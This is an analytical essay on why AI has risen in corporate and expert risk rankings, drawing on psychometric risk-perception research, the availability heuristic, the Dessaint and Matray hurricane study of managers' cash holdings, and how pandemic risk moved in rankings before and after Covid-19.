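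The expert result comes from only fifteen people from different professions, who rated hazards that mostly lay outside their own fields. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later argued that researchers had generalised from their ratings far too freely. Other evidence does show that experts and the public rank risks differently. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* cites a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. Opinion polls from about the same time put chemical waste and water pollution first and indoor air pollution much lower.

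### Feelings about risk and benefit

People tend to judge riskier technologies as less beneficial, although in reality risk and benefit often go together, since people have little reason to tolerate a dangerous technology that is also useless. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson proposed in 2000 that people base both judgements on a general feeling of liking or dislike, which they called the *affect heuristic*. In one of their two experiments, participants had to answer under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In the other, the researchers gave people information meant to make a technology such as nuclear power seem better or worse overall, and judgements of both its risk and its benefit changed as predicted.

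Neither the 1978 study nor its replication found any such relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 hazards. In 2013, perceived benefit accounted for less than 1% of the variation in perceived risk. This is probably because separate groups rated risk and benefit, so no participant's feelings could influence both ratings.

The inverse pattern is clear for AI when the same people make both judgements. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next ten years, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely, risky and useful each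 development was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| | Public | AI academics |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Perceived benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Expected likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |

Among the public, people who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit. The link was about half as strong among the academics, as one would expect if specialists judge risk and benefit more separately. But the academics were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and people who work on AI have professional reasons to think well of it. Some of the correlation may also come from respondents who tend to choose the favourable or unfavourable end of every scale.

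According to the affect heuristic, if growing dislike of AI had pushed it up the Allianz list, executives should also have come to see fewer benefits in it. In the 2026 survey, nearly half of them said AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, which looks more like a considered trade-off than general aversion. This would be a stronger test if Allianz Commercial reported whether the respondents who named AI as a top risk also saw little benefit in it.

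### What averages hide

Sjöberg's best-known objection is that psychometric studies usually average everyone's ratings of each hazard and then explain the differences between the averages. Averaging cancels out most of the disagreement between people, so the model appears to explain far more than it would if it were used to predict individual answers.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's data show how large the effect can be. They measured agreement among the 33 people who rated risk with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.37, which implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between pairs of participants' rankings. A model that perfectly predicted the group's shared ranking would therefore account for only about 35% of the variation in one person's ranking, but about 95% of the variation in the average ranking of all 33.

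The German data on AI have the same feature. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) averaged the public's ratings for each of 71 statements, and perceived risk and benefit then explained about 96% of the differences in overall value between statements. When the paper compared individuals instead, risk and benefit explained 82% of the differences among the public and 55% among the AI academics. Even these individual figures involve some averaging, since each person's score combines their answers to 15 statements.

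Fox-Glassman and Weber accept the criticism, warning that averaged data lose detail and probably make people's judgements look more consistent than they are. They argue that a broad view of many hazards is still useful, and that closely matching the 1978 study's method helped them to replicate and update its findings. Averaging is also defensible for risk rankings in particular, because a ranking is itself an aggregate of many people's answers. A theory of averages may therefore predict a risk's position even if it cannot predict which risks a given executive will name.

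The averages have also been stable. The ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk in 2013 correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and the ranking by benefit correlated at 0.91, even though the earlier group was more uniform and probably more politically alike.

### Where AI falls on the map

In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on the traditional nine scales. The scales predicted 81.8% of the differences in average perceived risk, tested on risks held back when fitting the model. But with so many risks, the underlying dimensions differed from the traditional ones. One dominant dimension, close to dread, had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained little more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also did not match the old idea of unknown risk, because ratings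 of newness and unfamiliarity were related at least as strongly to the first dimension. For a technology like AI, newness and dread may therefore be hard to separate.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* reports a similar problem with single hazards. In American surveys about Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, catastrophic impact, dread and fatality always grouped together, as did the two scales for unknown risk. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group for half of the subjects.

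AI also covers too many things to have a single place on a map of risks. Brauner and colleagues' German respondents gave the highest risk scores to criminals misusing AI (+68), AI supervising people's private lives (+67) and AI determining warfare (+66), and the lowest to AI being humorous (−23) and AI creating valuable art (−11). The statements rated riskiest describe harm that people cannot control and did not choose, two features of dreaded risks. The public also rated loss of human control over AI as more likely than the academics did. These results are indirect evidence that dread matters for AI, because the survey did not ask about dread. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, found that people attached less social value to the AI applications they thought riskier. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity,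 and Perceived Risk* notes that people may not see AI as a hazard in the first place.

The label on a survey's list could thus determine which kind of AI respondents have in mind. Hussain and colleagues found that a computer model trained on free associations, the first words people think of when they see a cue word, predicted 74.9% of the differences in perceived risk. Adding it to the nine scales raised their accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%, so these associations contain information about perceived risk that the scales miss. Allianz Commercial's new label for its AI category may call up much more specific images than the old one.

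Familiarity with AI does not consistently make people see it as more or less risky. In the German survey, people who felt readier to use AI saw slightly less risk in it (a correlation of −0.18), and older people saw slightly more (0.20). *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) also lists familiarity among the main influences, along with trust and privacy. But Lee and colleagues, as summarised by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier. An executive whose company adopts AI could therefore come to see it as either more or less risky.

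### From lay people to risk managers

The psychometric studies are most informative about how members of the public judge risks of death. Risk managers judge threats to a business, such as legal liability, which few people dread at a gut level. Scales for fatality and catastrophe were made for hazards like reactors and handguns, and would probably distinguish poorly between business risks. Managers also discuss risks with colleagues and record them in registers, so their answers should depend less on first feelings than those of online survey respondents.

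The experts in *Rating the Risks* differed from lay people because they had death statistics and used them. Risk managers have loss figures for fire, and to some extent for cyberattacks, but much less to go on for AI. Without a loss record, they have to rely on analogy, imagined worst cases and other people's opinions, much as lay people do. Business experience may not help much, since the ratings of the business people in that 1979 study followed the death statistics no better than those of the League of Women Voters members.

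The AI academics in Germany saw less risk in AI than the public did, whereas in 2026 AXA's risk experts ranked AI higher as a risk than the public did. These results are compatible because the two groups have different expertise, one in AI and the other in risk. People who build AI know its uses and may have a stake in it, while most of AXA's experts insure against losses and spend their careers thinking about what could go wrong.

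### Fixed qualities and a change within one year

It is unclear whether the qualities people see in AI can explain why the share of Allianz respondents naming it rose from 10% to 32% in one year. The size of the change can be roughly estimated if respondents' worry about AI, compared with the other risks on the list, follows a bell curve, and each respondent names AI once that worry passes a fixed level. That level is 1.28 standard deviations above the average respondent's worry when the share is 10%, and 0.47 above when it is 32%, so the average would have had to rise by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The gap in perceived risk between the German public and AI academics, calculated from Brauner and colleagues' test statistics, is about 0.5. The two scales differ, and some of the 0.8 may come from the new label or from weaker concern about other risks, but the one-year shift still looks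 larger than the gap between the academics and the public.

If AI's place on the map had stayed the same, it could not have caused that shift, but it could have made the shift larger. On this view, an incident, a warning or a new law triggers a response, and dread and unfamiliarity amplify it. The same trigger would then have much less effect on the ranking of a less dreaded hazard with a long record.

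But the qualities themselves may change. In 2013 participants rated general aviation, handguns and mountain climbing as much more catastrophic than participants had in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that vivid recent events contributed, including an airliner crash in San Francisco a few weeks before their survey. Nuclear power fell on the unknown axis, from an extreme position in 1978 to tenth of the 30 hazards. Two surveys 35 years apart cannot show whether such changes happened slowly or all at once. *Public health crisis as a stress test* describes risk perception as dynamic. People could also revise their view of AI for good reasons. For instance, if companies let AI systems act with less supervision, executives might fairly rate AI as less controllable than a year earlier.

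There is little direct evidence about what triggers these shifts, and the 2025 literature review found little systematic research on how perceptions of AI risk form in the first place. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different accounts of AI's risks, including dramatic warnings that AI threatens humanity. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, participants remained highly concerned about present problems such as job losses and discrimination, and still found them more worrying than the distant scenarios. But a single reading in an experiment is a much weaker trigger than a year of news and boardroom discussion, and the participants were not risk managers.

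Asking the kinds of people who fill in the annual surveys to rate AI repeatedly on the nine scales would help to separate the two explanations. If AI's citation share rose while its ratings for control, dread and newness stayed the same, a trigger would be the better explanation, and the share should fall once AI gets less attention. If the ratings also changed, executives would have changed their minds about what kind of risk AI is, and its higher rank would be more likely to last.

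## News coverage, attention and managers' reactions

News coverage is an obvious candidate for what changed executives' view of AI. An event, such as the failure of an AI system or the launch of a product, can affect a risk ranking this way only if editors choose to cover it. Managers must then remember the coverage weeks or months later, when they fill in a questionnaire, and pick AI as one of their three or five choices. Most events have no such effect, because editors ignore them, managers forget them or the survey closes first.

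### Ease of recall

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this shortcut the *availability heuristic*. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads people when an event is easy to recall for another reason, such as vividness or publicity. A driver who has just passed an overturned car thinks for a while that accidents are more likely, although the road is as safe as before.

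Respondents to a risk survey rely on recall to judge how serious a risk is. When they write their own answers, they also need it to think of the risk at all, whereas a prompted list names the risks for them. Recent news should therefore influence the free-text answers that the Bank of England collects more than the choices respondents make from Allianz's list.

### Causes of death in the newspapers

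Deaths are a good test of whether news coverage tracks danger, because official statistics give the true numbers. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death with coverage in two American newspapers. Disease killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, according to a passage quoted in the online essay *Charting Death*. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

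Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) linked news coverage to people's beliefs in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They counted the deaths that an Oregon daily reported on 184 days in 1975. The newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes they studied, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more Americans.

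The researchers then compared these counts with people's estimates of how many Americans die of each cause. Participants tended to overestimate the causes that the newspaper reported most often, relative to equally common causes. The correlation between press reports and this error was 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in another. This doesn't prove that the newspaper caused the errors. A murder is more newsworthy and more memorable than a death from diabetes, so people might overestimate murders even if they never read a newspaper.

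Lichtenstein and her colleagues warned 30 students that publicity and vividness distort such estimates and asked them to correct for it. These students did no better than 22 others who received no warning. The groups were small, but the result suggests that executives may be unable to discount headlines even when they know that headlines exaggerate.

The press still covers causes of death out of proportion to the number of people they kill. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. The three outlets differ in politics but chose very similar subjects. In a note on the method,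 Acisu (2025) reports similar results for a collection of more than 200 American news sources.

The most extreme figure is for terrorism, which received over 18,000 times more *New York Times* coverage than its share of deaths would imply. But the comparison uses only the 16 deaths in the United States, while the articles include terrorism in foreign conflicts. The imbalance would be smaller if both counts covered the same places.

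Coverage also responds little to changes in the number of deaths. Isch, in *Death in the news*, matched monthly deaths from 14 risks with articles from major American publishers between 1999 and 2020. Changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. If reporting on AI works the same way, newspapers will report chatbots' bizarre outbursts but miss thousands of small errors in invoices and forecasts, and executives will hear mainly about the outbursts.

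### Amplification and cascades

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out a framework for how a minor event can have large effects. Scientists, journalists, cultural groups and circles of friends act as "amplification stations", which can strengthen or weaken a signal as they pass it on. Amplification happens first as information about the risk travels, and then as people and institutions respond to it. Their responses have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits or new rules, which can reach people and firms unconnected to the original event. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) describes how low-level radiation often leads to great public concern and large economic costs, although experts consider the risk minor.

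Canadian newspapers' coverage of blood transfusions shows the later effects of news attention to a risk. *Media Risk Bias Feedback*, an annotated list of studies on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises a 2004 paper on the theoretical risk that donated blood could transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Journalists relied mainly on expert opinion rather than published medical evidence. The Red Cross withdrew blood for fear of contamination, which caused shortages and cost about $11 million. Whether this was an overreaction depends on the size of a danger that nobody could measure at the time, and AI presents the same difficulty.

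People can amplify a risk without help from journalists. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which the perceived risk grew as information on a controversial topic passed along a chain of people.

The framework describes where amplification can happen but makes few predictions about when it will. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more specific mechanism, the *availability cascade*. One person voices a fear, and others who hear it find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it easier for the next person to recall. Some people join in because they know little and treat other people's opinions as evidence, and others because they want approval or fear seeming indifferent. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a well-chosen incident.

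Sensible people can reach a wrong consensus this way. Suppose managers take turns saying, in front of each other, whether AI is a top risk. They begin with even odds, each has private evidence that is right two times in three, and each follows that evidence when everything else is balanced. If the first two say yes, the third can infer that both had evidence for yes. Even if the third manager's own evidence points to no, the odds are still two to one in favour, so the reasonable answer is yes. Because the third manager would say yes either way, that answer tells the fourth nothing new, and everyone afterwards says yes for the same reason.

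If AI is not a top risk, the first two managers will both be wrong one time in nine. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process restarts with the next pair. Overall, a wrong consensus forms one time in five. If a hundred such managers answered independently, their majority would almost never be wrong.

Managers talk to each other and read the press and last year's rankings before they answer a risk survey. A cascade can therefore develop before the survey, but not through the questionnaire, which they answer separately. A published ranking can amplify a concern, since executives learn from it what thousands of others are worried about. The Bank of England's promise of confidentiality removes most of the social pressure to name a fashionable risk, but not these earlier influences.

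Attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle* in American public opinion, using the environment as his main example. At first, experts know about a problem but the public pays little attention. A dramatic event then brings alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought the cycle was most likely when most people do not suffer from the problem and its causes also bring large benefits. AI fits that description fairly well, since many of Allianz's respondents see more benefit than risk in it. Downs also expected issues that had been through the cycle to keep more attention than they had before it. If he is right, AI should eventually fall in the rankings, as pandemics have, but not back to its 2022 position.

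### Firms just outside a hurricane's path

Most evidence on availability comes from students and the general public. Managers might be less prone to it, because they have data and committees to guide them and money at stake. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, tested this with American companies whose headquarters were close to a hurricane's path but outside it.

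Dessaint and Matray studied the 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that caused more than $5 billion of inflation-adjusted damage. For each damaged county they identified the five nearest undamaged ones, which lay on average 35 miles from the closest damaged county. Firms headquartered in these neighbouring counties had had a near miss. Dessaint and Matray compared them with firms elsewhere on the US mainland, and treated firms inside the damaged area separately. They used the quarterly accounts of 11,948 companies, excluding banks and utilities, from 1987 to 2011.

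Hurricanes suit the purpose because a manager whose county narrowly escapes one has no reason to revise the odds of being hit. About two hurricanes have struck the US mainland each year since 1850, with no trend, and a strike does not make another more likely over the following two years. Nobody can observe a manager's private estimate of the odds, so the researchers looked at cash holdings instead. Companies keep cash partly as a buffer against sudden losses, and a manager who becomes more afraid of such losses will tend to hold more of it.

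The method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change among distant firms from the change among the neighbours:

effect = (neighbours after − neighbours before) − (distant firms after − distant firms before)

Anything that affected all companies at the time, such as a recession, cancels out. Dessaint and Matray also searched the firms' regulatory filings from 1997 on for phrases that presented hurricanes as a risk, such as "susceptible to hurricanes". The table gives the estimated effect on neighbouring firms in each quarter, where quarter 0 is the quarter of the hurricane.

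| Quarter | Extra cash (percentage points of total assets) | Extra probability of mentioning hurricane risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.29 | −0.21 |

At the peak, the neighbours held about $15 million more cash than they otherwise would have and were 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk. The extra cash was gone within two years, and most of the extra mentions were gone within one. The cash estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level from the quarter of the hurricane to quarter 5, while the estimates for mentions are significant only in quarters 2 and 3.

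Both effects peaked six months or more after the storm, shortly before the next hurricane season. Dessaint and Matray suggest that managers were preparing for that season. A survey taken a month after an alarming event could therefore miss most of its effect.

Firms responded strongly to their first near miss and about 10% less strongly to their second, and from the third onwards the effect was close to zero. This pattern helps to rule out the possibility that neighbouring firms saved cash because the storm disrupted the regional economy, since that disruption would recur each time. Neighbouring firms' sales and profit margins also did not change significantly. American firms in earthquake zones raised their cash holdings after violent earthquakes abroad too, when local disruption could not be the cause.

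These firms returned to their normal buffers in under two years, which suggests that managers were not learning about a danger they had previously ignored. If they had been, they would have kept the higher buffer or reduced it slowly over many quiet years.

Dessaint and Matray also argue that the reaction was far too large. They estimate that a hurricane costs a firm it hits $14 million on average. Neighbouring firms had a 6% to 9% chance of being hit, so their expected loss was only about $0.8 million to $1.3 million. Comparing that loss with the $15 million of extra cash they held overstates the mistake, because a company that holds cash has not spent it. Investors' valuations are better evidence that the cash was excessive, since they valued each extra dollar at a neighbouring firm 29 cents lower than at a distant one. The main finding, that managers changed their cash buffers after a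 storm that had not changed the right amount to hold, does not depend on either comparison.

The experiment is the closest available evidence on how publicity and proximity affect the people who answer risk surveys, and it supports the availability account. But the hurricanes' effect on what firms wrote was small in absolute terms. Normally 1.3% of neighbouring firms' filings in a quarter mentioned hurricane risk, so a rise of 62% meant about one extra firm in 120. By comparison, AI's share in the Allianz survey rose by 22 percentage points. Executives may well name a risk more readily in a survey than in a legal filing, but a single alarming event would need a far larger effect than the hurricanes had to explain that rise. Large companies, which supply many of the Allianz answers, also reacted less than small ones. The researchers think this was partly because committees made more of the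 large companies' decisions.

Professional investors show a similar pattern. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes on environmental proposals between 2006 and 2020. Mutual funds in areas hit by a hurricane were significantly more likely to support such proposals immediately afterwards, even at companies the storm had not affected.

### The case for weak media effects

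Managers forty miles from a hurricane probably heard about it from friends, staff and suppliers, so the study measures the effect of proximity at least as much as that of news coverage. Wahlberg and Sjöberg (2000), in *Risk perception and the media*, reviewed the research on coverage and concluded that its influence is probably weak, even on people who follow the news heavily. They also thought news reporting was often less biased than people assume. They accepted that more information can raise perceived risk by making a danger easier to recall, but found that it changes people's view of the danger to society more easily than their view of the danger to themselves.

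That claim conflicts with a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data. A third of Americans who often got local crime news were highly concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely got it. But people who live in dangerous areas have more reason both to follow crime news and to worry, and people who worry may look for more news. The figures therefore don't show whether the coverage itself increased concern.

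The Bank of England's results on which risks firms would find hardest to manage allow a rough check of Wahlberg and Sjöberg's distinction between general and personal risk. If firms ranked their five risks at random, each risk would land in the top three 60% of the time. In early 2026, 44 of the 47 firms that named cyberattack ranked it in their top three, but only six of the 18 that named AI did the same. AI therefore looks more like a worry about the system than about the firm, and Wahlberg and Sjöberg would expect news to have the most influence on that kind of worry.

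The gap could also reflect what firms were worried about. Many had AI share prices in mind, and a firm can do little to manage a market crash. "Financial market disruption", a category with no such link to AI news, had an even lower ratio, six of 27. The weak-effects account fits Allianz's respondents less well, because they name risks to an industry they know well, and AI rose faster in their survey than in the Bank's.

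Our World in Data points out that news organisations also respond to what people want to read, because they need an audience. If executives and investors became worried about AI for other reasons, editors would have published more articles about it, and coverage would have risen alongside AI's ranking without causing the change.

### AI coverage and the dates of the surveys

Testing whether news coverage explains the shifts in AI's ranking would require comparing monthly counts of articles about AI's risks, or of internet searches, from 2022 to 2026 with the fieldwork dates. The article count would have to exclude passing mentions of AI, which are now common in stories about share prices, phones and films. When Acisu excluded articles that mentioned a cause of death only once, the number of articles often fell by half or more. Searches are an even rougher measure, since many people who search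 for "ChatGPT" want to use it and are not worried about it.

Even without such a count, the surveys limit what it could show. The table gives the readings just before and after AI's largest rise in each survey.

| Survey | Reading before the largest rise | Reading after it |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz | 10%, published January 2025 | 32%, October–November 2025 |
| AXA, experts | 4th, May–June 2025 | 1st, published October 2026 |
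| Bank of England | 20%, summer 2025 | 32%, January–February 2026 |
| New York Fed contacts | 50%, March–April 2026 | 87%, September–October 2026 |

The rise in Allianz's survey was over by November 2025, months before the New York Fed's began, so no single burst of coverage can account for both. The dates are consistent with a common cause in the second half of 2025 for the Allianz, AXA and Bank of England results. The New York Fed's contacts may have been reacting to later financial news, but if a different story can explain each survey, the claim that news coverage caused the rises becomes much harder to disprove.

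The early news coverage of ChatGPT is a problem for the simplest version of the account. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks it was a worldwide news story. Yet none of the 72 firms that answered the Bank of England in the first half of 2023 named AI among their five risks. If that round took place in January and February, as the 2026 one did, coverage had been building for only a couple of months, and the managers near hurricanes also took time to react. But two years after the launch, AI was still only tenth on the Allianz list. For coverage to explain the jump in 2025, either there must have been much more of it than in 2023, or it must have shifted from what chatbots could do to the harm they could cause a business.

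The rise in AI's share at the Bank has also lasted longer than the hurricane effect. Neighbouring firms' cash holdings returned to normal in under two years, and by the third near miss managers hardly reacted. The Bank's figure for AI has not fallen in any round since it first appeared in late 2023, and the latest rise was the largest. A single event followed by fading memory cannot produce that pattern. A sequence of new events could, if each seemed different enough from the last to count as a first near miss, and the concerns that people file under "AI" have widened. A growing danger would also produce the same pattern.

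Even if AI news coverage rose in step with the rankings, that would be weak evidence that coverage caused the rise. The Bank of England's eight readings for AI, which range from zero to 32%, have a correlation of 0.96 with their order in time. Almost anything that grew steadily over those years would match them closely, including spending on AI, the number of AI laws or failures, and news coverage.

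Real events can also drive coverage and concern at once. Concern about inflation almost vanished from the Bank's survey between late 2022, when UK inflation was at its highest for about forty years, and early 2026. Newspapers no doubt wrote much less about inflation by then too, but prices were rising far more slowly, and executives could see that for themselves. Ipsos similarly attributes AI's rise among AXA's experts to the speed at which AI is changing economies and to uncertainty about its effects. Rankings can also create coverage, since Allianz and AXA publicise their results and journalists report them.

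Dessaint and Matray avoided these problems by finding managers whose attention had changed while the danger had not. A similar test for AI might compare companies that use the same kinds of AI system but differ in how much they heard about a particular failure, because it happened in their city or dominated the news in their language. The results would be harder to interpret than with hurricanes. A storm that misses a firm gives it no information about the next storm, but an AI failure at one company may reveal a fault in a product that its neighbours also use, so a stronger reaction from them could be justified.

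## Pandemics: rankings before, during and after the event

Several organisations had surveyed people about infectious disease for years before 2020 and continued afterwards, so their rankings can be compared with what happened in the Covid-19 pandemic. Respondents ranked the risk low shortly before the pandemic and at or near the top during it. AXA's experts ranked it low again within three years.

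### Earlier alarms

Infectious disease had already risen and fallen in the World Economic Forum's rankings. Respondents put it first by impact in 2006, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*. It was still in the top five in 2007 and 2008, according to *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* from GARP, a professional body for risk managers. Governments were then preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which had killed people in Asia but did not spread easily from person to person. In 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the risk came second by impact. The trade magazine StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* calls this its only appearance in the top five. That conflicts with the rankings reported for 2006 to 2008, perhaps because the Forum's categories changed in between.

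Climate risks dominated the World Economic Forum's risk ranking from 2016. In the January 2020 ranking, infectious diseases were tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. The Forum had sent the survey to about 800 members of its network, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Respondents scored each risk from 1 to 5 on how likely it was over the next ten years and how much harm it would do if it happened. Scoring climate risks higher therefore did not require them to score infectious diseases lower, though the fall from second to tenth may simply have come from higher scores for other risks.

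### The jump

In a separate Forum survey, taken in the first half of 2020 as the virus spread, business leaders moved infectious disease up 28 places to second, according to *Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020). The insurers' surveys changed almost as much. Allianz (2020) ranked "Health issues (e.g. pandemic outbreak)" 17th in its January 2020 edition. A year later, Allianz (2021) reported that 40% of 2,769 respondents had named a pandemic. Among AXA's experts, the share who cited the risk rose from 23% to 56%, according to Asia Insurance Review.

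| Survey | Last edition before Covid-19 | First edition after it began |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, by impact | 10th, January 2020 | 1st, January 2021 |
| World Economic Forum, business leaders | 30th, 2019 | 2nd (32%), October 2020 |
| Allianz | 17th (3%), January 2020 | 2nd (40%), January 2021 |
| AXA, experts | 8th (23%), 2019 | 1st (56%), October 2020 |

Pandemic risk rose 37 points in one edition of the Allianz survey, much more than AI's 22-point rise five years later. Allianz also changed the label from "Health issues" to "Pandemic outbreak", but the new wording can't plausibly explain most of the rise. Allianz presumably changed it because of the same event that changed the answers, and something similar may have happened with AI.

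The 40% probably understates how far Covid-19 dominated the survey. Business interruption came first with 41%, and 59% of respondents named the pandemic as a main cause of it. Cyber incidents fell from first place to third, although more people named them than the year before. Climate change dropped to ninth with 13%, even though 2020 was the joint hottest year on record. In AXA's survey, the share of North American experts who considered climate change a major risk fell from 71% to 46% (AXA, 2020). Among all AXA's experts, pandemics led climate change by only two points, less than one and a half standard errors in a sample of about 2,600.

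Countries' rankings differed in ways that fit their exposure to pandemics. A pandemic was among the top three risks in 35 of the 38 countries that Allianz analysed, all except Japan, South Korea and Ghana. Japan and South Korea had far fewer COVID-19 deaths in 2020 than most of Europe and the Americas. Respondents in China had already ranked a pandemic seventh in the January 2020 edition, according to HR Asia. If Allianz collected those answers in October and November, as it did in 2025, they came before doctors had identified the new virus. Memories of SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2003, may explain why respondents there ranked the risk highly before those in other countries did.

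### What companies had told their investors

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, so legal filings are a useful second record of what managers had in mind. Most US listed companies must describe their main risks in the risk factor section of Form 10-K, their annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2018 only 509 of 2,427 companies, just under 21%, used any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "SARS" or "infectious disease" in that section. The count excludes health care and drug companies, which use such words to describe their ordinary business. The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6% of the filings.

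Mentions varied widely by industry. Three quarters of restaurant and hotel companies and 68% of food companies used at least one of the terms, compared with about 30% of retailers and fewer than 6% of oil companies. No coal or textile company used any. The four companies with the most mentions all did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had struck.

Industries that gave more of these warnings did not lose more when share prices collapsed between 3 February and 23 March 2020. The correlation between the share of an industry's companies mentioning the risk and the industry's stock return was 0.137, but it would have been clearly negative if the warnings had tracked exposure. With about 45 industries, the standard error is around 0.15, so the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. Food companies mentioned disease often, and their shares held up better than those of almost any other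 industry. Oil companies seldom mentioned it and lost nearly 60%, although a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of that loss. Many food companies were probably thinking of bird flu in poultry or illness among customers, and few companies in any industry seem to have imagined governments closing much of the economy.

Individual companies' warnings may have been more informative than these industry averages suggest. *Risk Disclosure Increases Stock Return Volatility*, from Kühne Logistics University, found that shares of companies that had disclosed epidemic risk in their 2019 reports fell when an epidemic struck and rose on good news about it. Investors seem to have treated the disclosure as a sign of real exposure.

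LexBlog (2020) published a survey of quarterly reports that companies listed on the two main US exchanges filed between 10 March and 13 April 2020, once the virus had spread. About 88.5% of the reports contained at least one new or updated risk factor.

### Firms that had been through SARS or H1N1

Managers also discuss risks in earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which they take questions from financial analysts. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Exposure to Epidemic Diseases*, searched 326,247 transcripts from 11,943 companies for the names of epidemic diseases. SARS came up in just over 20% of calls at its peak in early 2003, and managers quickly stopped mentioning it after the epidemic ended that July. Covid-19 came up in 40% of calls in the first quarter of 2020 and in almost all of them from the second quarter on.

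The researchers then asked whether earlier epidemics had changed how companies saw Covid-19. They measured how often each company had mentioned SARS in 2003 and H1N1 flu in 2009, and counted the negative words, such as "loss" or "decline", that managers used near mentions of Covid-19. They compared companies in the same country and industry, allowing for size and how much each one talked about Covid-19. Companies that had mentioned the earlier epidemics more were slightly less negative, with 2.3% fewer negative words, relative to the average, for each standard deviation increase in past mentions. They did not differ significantly in how often they spoke of risk or uncertainty on their calls.

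This could mean that companies had learned from earlier epidemics. Some said they had spread their supply lines because of SARS, and United Airlines told analysts in 2013 that H1N1 had taught it to keep its capacity flexible. But Hassan and his colleagues point out that SARS and H1N1 were much smaller shocks, so companies might have overestimated how well prepared they were. In January 2020 the hospital company HCA Healthcare told analysts that SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had not affected its emergency departments. For most companies the earlier epidemics were near misses, and managers near hurricanes also reacted less with each near miss. There is little evidence for either explanation. The abstract of the 2021 revision omits the result, and in a footnote Hassan and his colleagues say only that firms might have learned from earlier outbreaks.

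### The defence of the January 2020 rankings

The usual defence of the organisers is that they ask about the near future and that no one could have known a pandemic was weeks away. This is fair for the Allianz ranking, which covers "the next 12 months and beyond". Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of epidemic records, that a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year. At that rate, someone who named a pandemic every year would see none in 49 years out of 50. An executive with only three choices could reasonably choose a cyberattack or a fire instead, and even a perfectly informed respondent might have done so in autumn 2019.

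The defence is weaker for AXA's survey, which looks five to ten years ahead, and for the Forum's, which looked ten years ahead. If the chance of such a pandemic is 2% a year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over five years and 18% over ten.

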